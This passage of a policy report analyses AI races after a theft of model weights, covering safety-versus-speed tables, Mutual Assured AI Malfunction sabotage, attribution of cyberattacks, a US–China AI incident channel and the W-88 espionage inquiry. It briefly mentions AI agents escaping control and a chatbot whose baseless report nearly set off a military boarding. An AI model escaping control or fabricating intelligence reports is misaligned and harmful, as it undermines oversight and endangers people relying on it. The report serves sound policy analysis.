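If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.25 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.25, which would give it an expected result of almost 0.25. If it lets the leader win, it gets half the value of a success that happens half the time, which is also 0.25, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

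The paper compares this with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability, and one in which no team knows even that. With two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

The race is safest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams will also take large risks if their capabilities are close. That is why knowing the rival's capability does harm in the first column, where capabilities vary widely and the teams are bitter enemies. In the second column, weak teams are common, and knowing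 the rival's capability helps.

The model assumes that the better score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version,

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, both sides have an even chance whatever their scores. As m grows, the result approaches the earlier model, in which the better score wins for certain.

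They find that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6. If complete safety takes six months of work, a one-month lead is a sixth of a point in score, which at m = 6 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning. Openness reduces the risk when a month's lead gives a smaller chance than that, and increases it, though perhaps not by much, when the chance is larger. With the same μ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for a race in which the better score always wins, give a 49% risk whether capabilities are public or private.

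Decisiveness probably rises as the goal gets closer. When estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists in several countries were publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work much better, and they spent heavily on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that states race harder once they can predict what extra effort will achieve. On their account, news of a theft is more dangerous when a developer thinks it is months from a decisive breakthrough than when nobody knows how to get there.

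Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also do damage by starting a race that may continue after the mistake is discovered. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans discovered that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' four, yet by 1965 they had built more than 1,000.

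Theft creates a risk that the simplest of these race models leave out, because a thief can cause a disaster without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's carelessness matters. In the version where neither side knows its own capability, if the loser's carelessness matters as much as the winner's and the two sides are complete enemies, each may do as little as half the safety work it would do if only the winner's carelessness mattered. Each side bears the whole burden of its own caution, but that caution now does less to protect it.

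A secret theft doesn't quite fit any of the three cases, because the thief knows it has nearly caught up while the victim believes it is well ahead. If the victim discovers the theft and keeps quiet, both know the true gap, but the thief doesn't know that the victim knows it.

### Six months of lead, cut to one

Suppose a developer believes its rival is six months behind. It plans to stop making its model more capable for those six months and work on safety, then go ahead with a system that could transform the economy or the balance of military power. Then it receives a report that the rival has stolen a version only one month older than the developer's current best. Assume for now that the rival has as many chips as the developer and can progress just as fast.

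Suppose also that going ahead immediately has a 30% risk of disaster, and that each month of safety work removes four percentage points. Six months of work leaves a risk of 6%, and one month leaves 26%. The rival would do no safety work. The developer counts its own success as 1, the rival's as 0.5 and a disaster as 0, so higher numbers are better in this table:

| | Theft is real | No theft |
|---|---|---|
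| Keep to six months of safety work | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Cut it to one month | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The 0.35 comes from the rival going first and succeeding 70% of the time, with the developer valuing the rival's success half as much as its own. Cutting the safety work is better once the probability of theft exceeds 0.20/(0.20 + 0.39), or about 34%.

This threshold depends heavily on how the developer values the rival's success. If the developer valued it as highly as its own, keeping to the plan after a theft would be worth 0.70, and the threshold would rise to 83%. If it thought the rival's success as bad as a disaster, the threshold would fall to 21%. RAND's participants disagreed over much the same question.

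A policy of assuming theft is dangerous here. A developer that puts the probability of theft at 50% and values the rival's success at 0.5 will cut its safety work on suspicion alone. If there was no theft, it has raised the risk of disaster from 6% to 26% with no benefit. Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.10 to this developer, all of it from cases where the rival has no stolen weights and the developer can safely take its six months. Good intelligence would therefore slow this race on average.

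The six months are also uncertain. Defense One (2026), reporting on a war game, quotes an estimate that China is three to five months behind, compared with Rosen and Covino's seven to eight. According to most assessments relayed in CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, China either already has models with strong hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. That range is wider than the five months the theft removes in this example, so a developer could react correctly to the theft and still misjudge how much time it has.

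### What the thief's chips change

If the thief has fewer chips, a one-month gap lasts longer than a month. A rival that works at half the developer's pace needs two months to cover what the developer did in one. If the developer uses exactly the time available, the results are:

| Thief's pace compared with the developer's | Time for safety work | Risk of disaster | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
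| Equal | 1 month | 26% | 0.74 |
| Half | 2 months | 22% | 0.78 |
| One third | 3 months | 18% | 0.82 |
| One sixth | 6 months | 6% | 0.94 |

If the rival moves at one sixth of the pace, the developer should keep its original plan, which still works. If it cut the safety work to one month anyway, it would lose as much as in a false alarm, even though the report of theft was correct. The developer therefore needs to know about the rival's chips as well as the stolen weights. The chips should be easier to find out about, because large data centres are hard to hide.

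The chip shortage can ease, however. In December 2025 the Trump administration authorised sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste* describes as better than any Chinese AI chip. A government that learned of a theft could restrict such sales to lengthen its developers' lead without anyone cutting safety work. If the report of a theft were wrong, the government would have lost exports and angered China, but the restrictions would be easier to reverse than a rushed release. They would not affect chips already delivered, however quickly the government acted. In *AI 2027* the White House tightens its chip controls only in August, six months after the theft.

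#### Speeding up

The case for speeding up is that whoever wins the race decides how careful to be, and a developer that cares about safety would rather make that decision itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, gives this some support. In that model, when the two sides are only moderately hostile, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Staying ahead might therefore prevent a careless release by the thief.

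But the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states a finding that weighs against speeding up. If a thief reacts the same way, it will become more reckless as the leading developer pulls ahead. Speeding up also won't help if the thief can steal the next model too, so the developer should first fix the weakness that allowed the theft. The fewer chips the thief has, the less reason the developer has to hurry, because the thief is falling further behind anyway.

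#### Holding course

A developer can reasonably keep to its plan if it thinks the report of a theft is probably wrong, or if the thief has too few chips to use the model for large-scale research. But it may underestimate how much more the thief can do with the same chips. A stolen model can help write more efficient training code, and in *AI 2027* it quickly helps DeepCent use its mix of processors better.

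Competition among American companies may have ruled out the original plan even without the theft. If two domestic rivals are one month behind, as in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, a company that cares about beating them never had six months to spend. The theft cuts its lead over China to one month, which is all the lead it had over its nearest competitors anyway. The theft then matters more to the government than to the company, because the government could have used the longer lead over China to get all the American companies to slow down together, and now has less time to do it.

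#### Negotiating

If both sides agreed to pause, the developer could do its full six months of safety work. In the example, the agreement is worth 0.94 to the developer if the rival complies and 0.35 if the rival secretly continues and goes first. Cutting the safety work to one month is worth 0.74, so the developer should accept an agreement it cannot check only if it thinks the rival is at least 66% likely to comply. If the developer does not mind who wins, the threshold falls to 17%.

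Inspection improves these odds, provided that it detects cheating before the rival catches up. If both sides have equal chips, inspectors have a month. If the rival has half as many and moves at half the pace, they have two months. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competition between AI companies. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

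*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state may accept that risk if winning brings complete dominance, but a moratorium looks better if the winner gains a smaller advantage over the loser. News of a theft might therefore favor a moratorium by convincing the leading state that it cannot count on a large advantage for long.

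A thief that is short of chips has a reason to want a deal, because it expects to lose the race, but the same shortage gives the leader a reason to refuse. This happens in *AI 2027*, where China approaches American diplomats about arms control and gets nowhere. The leader might be more willing to negotiate if it expected the thief to obtain more chips soon.

The leading country would not have to reveal how it learned of the theft, since both governments could discuss limits on AI without mentioning it. Because the theft can't be undone, an agreement would have to limit what both sides do with their chips, and inspectors would have to be able to check that they comply.

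## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: sabotage and the cost of a false alarm

A government that cannot get an agreement to limit AI, or does not trust the one it has, could threaten to sabotage its rival's AI instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to compete for superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think no great power would let a rival build it alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

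They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have ruined itself by launching a nuclear attack. The comparison is loose because a nuclear power can wait to retaliate until the other side has attacked, while under MAIM a state has to act before the rival finishes its project, based on what it believes the rival is building.

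### What each step requires

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps, from spying to war. Each needs different intelligence:

| Step | What the state does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the rival's AI projects | Which laboratories matter |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil training without anyone noticing | Which training run to spoil, and how to reach it |
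| Overt cyberattack | Disables a data centre's cooling or power | Which site runs the project, and who else depends on its power |
| Physical strike | Destroys the data centre | What the project is for, and whether the rival could resume it elsewhere |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens things the rival values outside AI | What the rival intends |

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is being used to run a chatbot or to try to build superintelligence. To learn that, a state needs an informant, an intercept or access to the rival's network, and sabotage may end that access. For example, a hacker who uses a hidden connection to shut down the cooling system will probably lose that connection.

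Covert sabotage also works poorly as a threat because the target may not realize it was attacked. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts and poor engineering. This protected the attackers from retaliation, but it also gave Iran no reason to fear another attack.

Covert sabotage is harder against a rival that has stolen weights, because the original developer has already done the training that a saboteur would want to spoil. The saboteur could still interfere with the rival's later training or corrupt its copy of the model. But the weights take up only a few terabytes, which fit on a handful of disks, and any competent thief would keep backup copies.

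### Would stolen weights justify an attack?

Possessing stolen weights would not by itself justify sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The test is whether a project is "destabilizing", meaning that it is a bid for an AI monopoly. A thief that copies the leader's model has at best caught up, since the leader still has the original.

A diagram in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues lists stolen model weights as a form of covert sabotage, so a Chinese theft of an American model could itself be a way of deterring an American monopoly. They also think it implausible that a developer could secure its weights against a superpower, and if such theft is to be expected, it is a poor trigger for an attack.

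A thief that put most of its chips to work on automated AI research with the stolen model, and seemed likely to overtake the owner, would be making the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent. An American president who bombed a Chinese data centre because of the theft alone would be punishing China for catching up. The cyberattacks in *AI 2027* are closer to that kind of punishment than to MAIM, because the president orders them soon after the theft, while China is still behind.

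### Objections and replies

Sabotage cannot undo the theft if the thief has hidden copies of the weights. MAIM's supporters can reply that sabotage only has to destroy the thief's chips, which are much harder to hide. Destroying them would stop large-scale research but not hacking, which needs few chips, so the more immediate danger would remain.

The threshold for acting is also vague. "Destabilizing" could describe a training run, a research programme or a speech, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call both surveillance and setting thresholds "wicked problems". *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an older proposal in which countries would first sign an agreement and then be ready to destroy a data centre that broke its terms. Such an agreement would at least have made the threshold clear to everyone.

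Some vagueness about what would provoke a state may be useful, because a state that names an exact limit invites its rival to stop just short of it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) also finds that a defender can sometimes do better by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. But uncertainty about how hard a state can hit back is different from uncertainty about what would provoke it, because a rival that doesn't know the limit may cross it by accident.

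Critics have focused most on whether anyone could see the line being crossed, as in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. According to MIRI, the strategy assumes that other states can spot dangerous progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Theft weakens that assumption because a thief skips the months of training in a very large data centre that a rival developing its own frontier model would need. The thief would still need a great many chips to overtake the owner, but a state considering sabotage could see those chips without knowing what they were being used for.

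*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the more basic objection that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It argues that each side would be guessing at the other's progress and intentions, and that this would lead to miscalculation and conflict. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is only slightly less dismissive of MAIM.

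*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) starts from the claim that states would threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI endangered their survival, and proposes stabilising measures to turn this impulse into deterrence. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would end sabotage. But it leaves open how much evidence a state should have before it acts, a question that matters most for states already inclined to attack.

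### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models cyberattacks with one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then sees a signal, which may be wrong or may show nothing unusual, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

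The cost to the defender of hitting an innocent party is set at 1, and the benefit of retaliating is y, a number between 0 and 1. Hitting the guilty party is therefore worth y, and hitting an innocent one is worth y − 1. The defender should retaliate when

probability of guilt ≥ 1 − y

If y is 0.25, the defender needs to be 75% sure. This is the action threshold from the opening example in another form.

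A defender can raise a false alarm, miss an attack, or blame the wrong attacker. The Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm in 2018 when it reported what looked like a Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to run a test. Iran failed to notice Stuxnet. Blaming the wrong attacker nearly had worse results in 1998, when three teenagers in California and Israel broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

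The defender has to divide its suspicion among the possible attackers, so each of them benefits when another becomes more aggressive. Russian military hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics used North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was already an obvious suspect. A thief of AI weights could also make another suspect look responsible.

Baliga and colleagues find that four kinds of improvement in the defender's information always strengthen deterrence, while two can weaken it. The right-hand column gives invented examples for stolen weights.

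| Improvement | Effect on deterrence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks whose source is always clear | Stronger | An informant in one rival's laboratory |
| Missing attacks that the defender would have blamed on the wrong party | Stronger | Dropping a test that confuses criminals with a state |
| Fewer false alarms | Stronger | A monitor that stops mistaking backups for theft |
| Detecting more attacks, and identifying the source as well as before | Stronger | Checking every large transfer of data |
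| Detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify | Can be weaker | Spotting thefts that pass through several countries |
| Refining a signal that already justified retaliation | Can be weaker | A telltale phrase that only some copies of the model produce |

A warning that often points to the wrong culprit makes the defender doubt it even when it is right, which explains the odd-looking second row. After 1998, for example, American officials had reason to distrust any sign of an Iraqi attack that a teenager could also have produced.

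The paper illustrates the fifth row with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran needs to be 75% sure before it retaliates. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. When an attack looks Israeli, it is Israeli 76% of the time, and when it looks Saudi, it is always Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases. But Iran misses a third of each country's attacks.

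Now suppose Iran learns to detect Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they all look Saudi. Only 38% of the attacks that look Saudi would now be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli. The chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62%, below Iran's threshold, so Iran stops retaliating for those as well. Both countries then attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates, even though it is better at detecting attacks than before.

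The last row shows what happens if American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but find it in just a third of the North Korean attacks they detect. The snippet proves that an attack is North Korean, but an attack without it now seems less likely to be North Korean than before, so the United States retaliates for it less often. With the paper's numbers, North Korea attacks in 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%.

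Both results depend on the attackers knowing what the defender can detect. A defender that improves its intelligence in secret can only gain. But MAIM depends on a rival believing that someone would notice its bid for dominance, and the more a state reveals about how it would notice, the easier it is for the rival to hide.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model fits weight theft imperfectly, because it deals with punishing a past attack, while MAIM is about stopping a project. Its advice on uncertain cases still applies. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they imagine a thief who takes the plans of a new fighter jet and leaves a trail that appears to lead to China. They recommend retaliating hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that a state that retaliates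 against every attack may hit the wrong country and start a catastrophic conflict.

### How sure a saboteur should be

If a wrongful attack does k times as much harm as a justified one does good, the action threshold is k/(k + 1). The table also shows how reliable a government's source would have to be for its report to meet that threshold, assuming the government initially thinks a dangerous project is 60% likely and the source reports 80% of such projects.

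| Cost of a wrongful attack, compared with the gain from a justified one | Confidence needed | Highest acceptable false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 75% | 40% |
| 9 times | 90% | 13% |
| 19 times | 95% | 6% |
| 99 times | 99% | 1.2% |

A report from the better source in the opening example, which has a false alarm rate of 10%, would justify an attack in the first two rows but not in the others. A second report from an equally good and fully independent source would raise the government's confidence from 92% to about 99%. But fully independent sources are hard to find. If a rival makes unexpectedly fast progress with its own model, an informant and a satellite analyst may both wrongly conclude that it is using a stolen one.

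These figures include no risk of war from a justified attack, but a state whose data centre explodes may go to war whether or not it was guilty. Suppose a justified strike is worth 100 units and a wrongful one −50 if no war follows, and that a war subtracts 1,000.

| Chance that the strike leads to war | Justified strike | Wrongful strike | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +100 | −50 | 33% |
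| 2% | +80 | −70 | 47% |
| 5% | +50 | −100 | 67% |
| 8% | +20 | −130 | 87% |
| 10% | 0 | −150 | No confidence is enough |

Once the chance of war reaches 10%, better intelligence about the project no longer helps, because even a government that is certain would gain nothing by striking. Hidden copies of the weights lower that threshold. If the thief can resume half of its work elsewhere, a justified strike is worth 50 instead of 100. The government then needs to be 70% sure that a strike is justified when the chance of war is 2%, and should not strike at all when the chance is 5%.

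Someone who expects a rival's superintelligence to end their country's independence would put the gain far above 100 and would accept much weaker evidence. This is the main argument for MAIM, but it applies to a project that is close to superintelligence. It gives little support for attacking a thief that has only caught up.

The less drastic steps are easier to justify. Spying on the rival does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and it may correct the mistake. Covert sabotage that ruins a few weeks of training might do three times as much harm if the suspicion is wrong as it does good if the suspicion is right. A missile strike belongs near the bottom of either table. A government that escalates one step at a time can also gather evidence between steps, though a rival may behave suspiciously just because it is under covert attack.

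### The incident channel of September 2026

Before a government attacks, it could ask the other side. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel that might seem suited to this.

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Six days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the result, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version is almost identical but says "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

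Neither announcement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that what each side would have to tell the other was also unclear. Bessent gave the fullest account of the notification system's purpose in an interview with Axios. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that the talks had covered AI agents that escape control and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. Both governments would like to avoid these dangers. The published accounts do not mention stolen weights, a case in which one government would be accusing the other.

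A false alarm may have helped to create the channel. In spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN revealed this on 18 September, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The Pentagon would not comment. Two days after CNN's report, Bessent was discussing the channel with Chinese officials, but neither government has linked the two events, and the timing is weak evidence that one led to the other.

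In that case, one more careful reading by the Americans was enough. A call to Beijing would have produced a denial, which American commanders would have expected whether Beijing was guilty or innocent. The same goes for stolen weights. Suppose Washington is 92% sure that China is running a stolen model, and that China would deny it every time if innocent and 98% of the time if guilty. After the denial, Washington should still be almost 92% sure. Asking would also have told China what Washington suspected, and perhaps put its source at risk.

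An inspection would be more informative. Suppose an innocent government would let inspectors into its largest AI data centre and satisfy them 80% of the time, and a guilty one would do so 20% of the time. If the inspection went well, Washington's confidence would fall from 92% to 74%, which would rule out any attack that required 90% confidence. If China refused or failed the inspection, Washington's confidence would rise to 98%. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden copy of the weights, but the right thing to check for MAIM is what the data centre is doing. Neither government has said that the channel will involve inspections.

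The channel could still have some use after a theft. If the weights passed from the thief to a terrorist group, a warning would fall within the subjects Bessent described, and both governments would want it to get through. The owner could also warn the thief about dangerous behaviour it had found in the model, if it was willing to reveal that it knew of the theft. A government whose data centre had failed by accident could ask whether it was under attack before retaliating, though it would have the same trouble believing the answer.

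None of this was possible yet in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. Huxiu identified an unresolved dispute over who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security, and whether one side could set the reporting threshold alone. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If a sabotage operation went wrong, the memorandum might matter more than the AI channel, because the officers communicating under it would decide whether to shoot back.

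## The W-88 warhead inquiry, 1995–2000: strong evidence of possession, weak evidence of theft

Before a government accuses a rival of stealing AI weights, or sabotages the rival's data centres, it should know what the rival has. To prevent another theft, it also has to know how the rival got it. In 1995 American intelligence acquired unusually good evidence that China possessed classified details of the W-88 nuclear warhead. Investigators treated this evidence as if it also showed who had leaked the details. By late 2000 one scientist had spent nine months in jail, and investigators still did not know the source of the leak.

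### A document from 1988

The W-88, a compact warhead carried on American submarines' Trident II missiles, was the most advanced warhead in the US arsenal in the 1990s. China also wanted compact warheads, because they fit on mobile missiles, which are harder to destroy. When it began testing them in 1992, some American analysts suspected that stolen designs had helped. In April 1995 analysts at the Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, put that suspicion in writing.

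By August they had better evidence. A "walk-in", someone who volunteers information to an intelligence service, had given the CIA a secret Chinese document dated 1988. It contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report to Congress last updated in 2006.

Nobody could explain why the walk-in had brought the documents. If Chinese intelligence was behind the delivery, it may have wanted to make China's arsenal look more formidable, start a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or cast suspicion on Chinese students there so that they would come home. It may also have made a mistake. Other suggestions were that the walk-in was selling the documents for money, or that one of China's rivals had planted them in Taiwan.

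In July 1996 the CIA sent a warning about the document to the agencies that had received it. The government has blacked out the details of the warning, but a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox later reported that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in. The FBI suspended its investigation of the leak for almost three weeks, until the Energy Department assured the bureau that the original analysis still held.

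The document did show possession, because only someone who had the classified details could have written them down, whatever the messenger's motives. The one exception is if a rival planted the document, which would show that somebody had the secrets but not that China did. Similarly, if a stranger handed over part of a stolen weights file, it would prove that someone had the file, even if a government had sent it to look more dangerous. It would not show how that government got the file.

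### What the weapons designers concluded

Federal prosecutor Randy Bellows later investigated the government's handling of the case and presented his findings in the Justice Department's *The Bellows Report* (2000). When the department released two heavily censored chapters in August 2001, the Federation of American Scientists (2001) called the report a case study in how not to conduct a counterintelligence investigation.

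One of those chapters, the Justice Department's *The Predicate*, describes how the Energy Department assembled a group of weapons designers and intelligence analysts in July 1995. The group met four times and on 8 September produced two pages containing nine conclusions. The designers agreed that China had acquired some classified information, which had helped it see what was achievable and avoid dead ends. But they thought that the loss was limited and that China might have made its advances on its own. Only one member dissented, on two of the nine points.

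Judging how much a theft helped is harder than showing that it happened. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited China's weapons programme, said its scientists told him they had been working on small warheads since the 1970s. They said a lack of supercomputers had held them back until a successful test in September 1992. The Chinese scientists had an obvious reason to deny copying, but their account is consistent with the designers' finding.

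A calculation with invented numbers shows why the document mattered more than the tests. Suppose, as in the report's opening example, that the chance of theft is 60% before any new evidence. If rapid progress follows 80% of thefts but also occurs in 50% of cases without theft, seeing it raises the probability to only 71%, just below the 73% that the government in that example needed before responding strongly. If documents with matching classified details turn up after 80% of thefts but in only 1% of cases without theft, finding one raises the probability from 60% to 99%.

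With AI, a rival's sudden progress would be at least as ambiguous, because the rival might have read published research, hired good people or distilled the model. Distillation can copy a model's odd habits, so finding them in a rival's model would not prove that it contains the stolen weights. The closest equivalent to the 1988 document would be a piece of the weight file.

### Four reviews

Four official reviews of the case in 1999 and 2000 agreed that China had American secrets but differed on how much those secrets had helped it.

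| Review | What China had | How much it helped | Who leaked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence damage assessment, April 1999 | Classified information obtained by espionage, including basic design information on several modern weapons | It probably sped up work on future weapons | Named nobody |
| Cox Committee, May 1999 | Stolen information on seven warheads | It gave China designs "on a par with our own" | Named nobody |
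| President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, June 1999 | Some secrets, but not a near-duplicate of the W-88 | Agreed with the damage assessment | Found plausible inferences but no proof |
| Bellows, May 2000 | A limited amount about the W-88 | It helped China avoid dead ends | Found that the FBI had searched too narrowly |

The damage assessment is the most convincing source on the benefit to China. Its key findings, published with the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), list espionage as one contributor alongside scientific conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified American documents and China's own research. The assessors thought they could not determine how much each had mattered. They also found that China had not yet deployed any new nuclear weapon as a result.

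The Cox Committee went further than the public evidence allowed. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist at Stanford, complained that it made largely unsupported allegations of theft and either overstated the effects or did not state them. A former lawyer for the committee replied that almost all the important findings rested on classified information. That may be true, but the damage assessors also had access to classified information, and a panel of outside experts agreed with their more cautious conclusions. Politicians paid less attention to those conclusions, and in June the Carnegie Endowment (1999) wrote that the damage assessment had been "lost in the political firestorm".

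### How the search narrowed to one man

The FBI never received the designers' two pages. Energy Department intelligence officials briefed its agents in person on 31 October 1995, without a weapons designer present. The officials said the whole group had found a much broader loss of W-88 secrets than the designers had actually found. Bellows wrote that, as a result, the FBI spent years "investigating the wrong crime".

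A fuller copy of the Justice Department's *The Predicate* traces part of the error to the FBI. In July 1995 an FBI supervisor told the Energy Department that there was not yet enough evidence for a full investigation, and discussed showing at least a "high probability" that China had obtained warhead data. In September the department wrote to the FBI in the same terms and attributed the conclusion to the designers, who had never reached it. The FBI had made this claim more likely by telling the department what it needed to show.

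Investigators also had a suspect before they had most of the evidence. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born physicist at Los Alamos, and his wife Sylvia appear in notes from an Energy Department meeting on 6 June 1995, before the designers had met or the document had arrived.

The department then ran its own inquiry with one investigator and an agent on loan from the FBI. They looked for employees who had worked with W-88 information and travelled to China. The department had no authority over the Navy or its contractors, so it searched only its own sites, and it did not search all of them. In May 1996 it told the FBI that Lee was the only person it had found with "opportunity, motivation and legitimate access". Two days later the FBI opened a full investigation of only the Lees.

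Other employees in the Energy Department's own report had also had access and visited China, according to the Justice Department's *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, another of Bellows's chapters. He wrote that the inquiry should have left several suspects but produced only the Lees. He found no evidence of racial bias, and blamed the careless elimination of other suspects and existing suspicion of Lee. Members of both chambers of Congress were less sure that ethnicity had played no part, and each chamber passed a resolution on prejudice against Asian Americans.

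Secrecy made the mistake harder to catch. To protect the document, the CIA had forbidden anyone to discuss its contents with staff at the weapons laboratories. In February 1996 the investigators consulted someone at Los Alamos who knew the W-88 and the laboratory's archives but had never seen the document. Bellows thought this person could have told them where else the information had gone, if given an accurate account of the document.

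In September 1996 a weapons scientist told the FBI that plans for the W-88 would have been available to the Navy, contractors and others. The agents wrote this down, but the investigation continued as before. A year later the CIA produced its own study of China's programme, with an FBI summary attached. The summary repeated what the Energy Department had told the FBI, so a White House reader could have mistaken one office's opinion for agreement between two agencies.

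### The case against Wen Ho Lee

Lee had worked at Los Alamos for 20 years, writing computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. In 1982 he had telephoned a scientist at another laboratory who was suspected of spying for China. During an approved visit to Beijing in 1988, two Chinese weapons scientists came to his hotel room and asked about the detonation of a warhead. Lee said he had not answered, but he failed to report the conversation until December 1998. These were reasons to investigate him, but they were little evidence of who had leaked the W-88 information.

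The lie detector tests were also inconclusive. Examiners working for the Energy Department told Lee in December 1998 that he had passed, and prosecutors later conceded this in court, but Bellows concluded that the examiners had misread the charts. The FBI said Lee failed a second test in February. Meanwhile, the FBI's Albuquerque office had begun to doubt that he was the right suspect and had a list of ten other people to look into.

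On 7 March 1999 an FBI agent threatened Lee with electrocution and told him he had failed the first test, which prosecutors later conceded was untrue. Los Alamos dismissed him the next day, and officials publicly identified him as the suspect. Separately, a search of his office had by then revealed that he had copied large numbers of weapons files to an open computer network and then to portable tapes. Lee said the copies were backups.

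In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. Some carried a maximum sentence of life in prison, but none accused him of passing secrets to anyone. A judge denied him bail, and guards kept him in solitary confinement, shackled much of the time.

The case weakened the following summer. John Richter, a leading weapons designer, testified that 99% of the information in the files was already public, and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee at the first bail hearing. The laboratory had also formally classified the files as secret only after dismissing Lee. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologised to him, saying that senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation and each of us who is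 a citizen of it".

Lee had broken the rules on handling secret files, but his plea did not show that he had given China the W-88 design, or even that the leak came from Los Alamos. FBI agents later dug through a landfill for tapes he said he had thrown away and reportedly did not find them.

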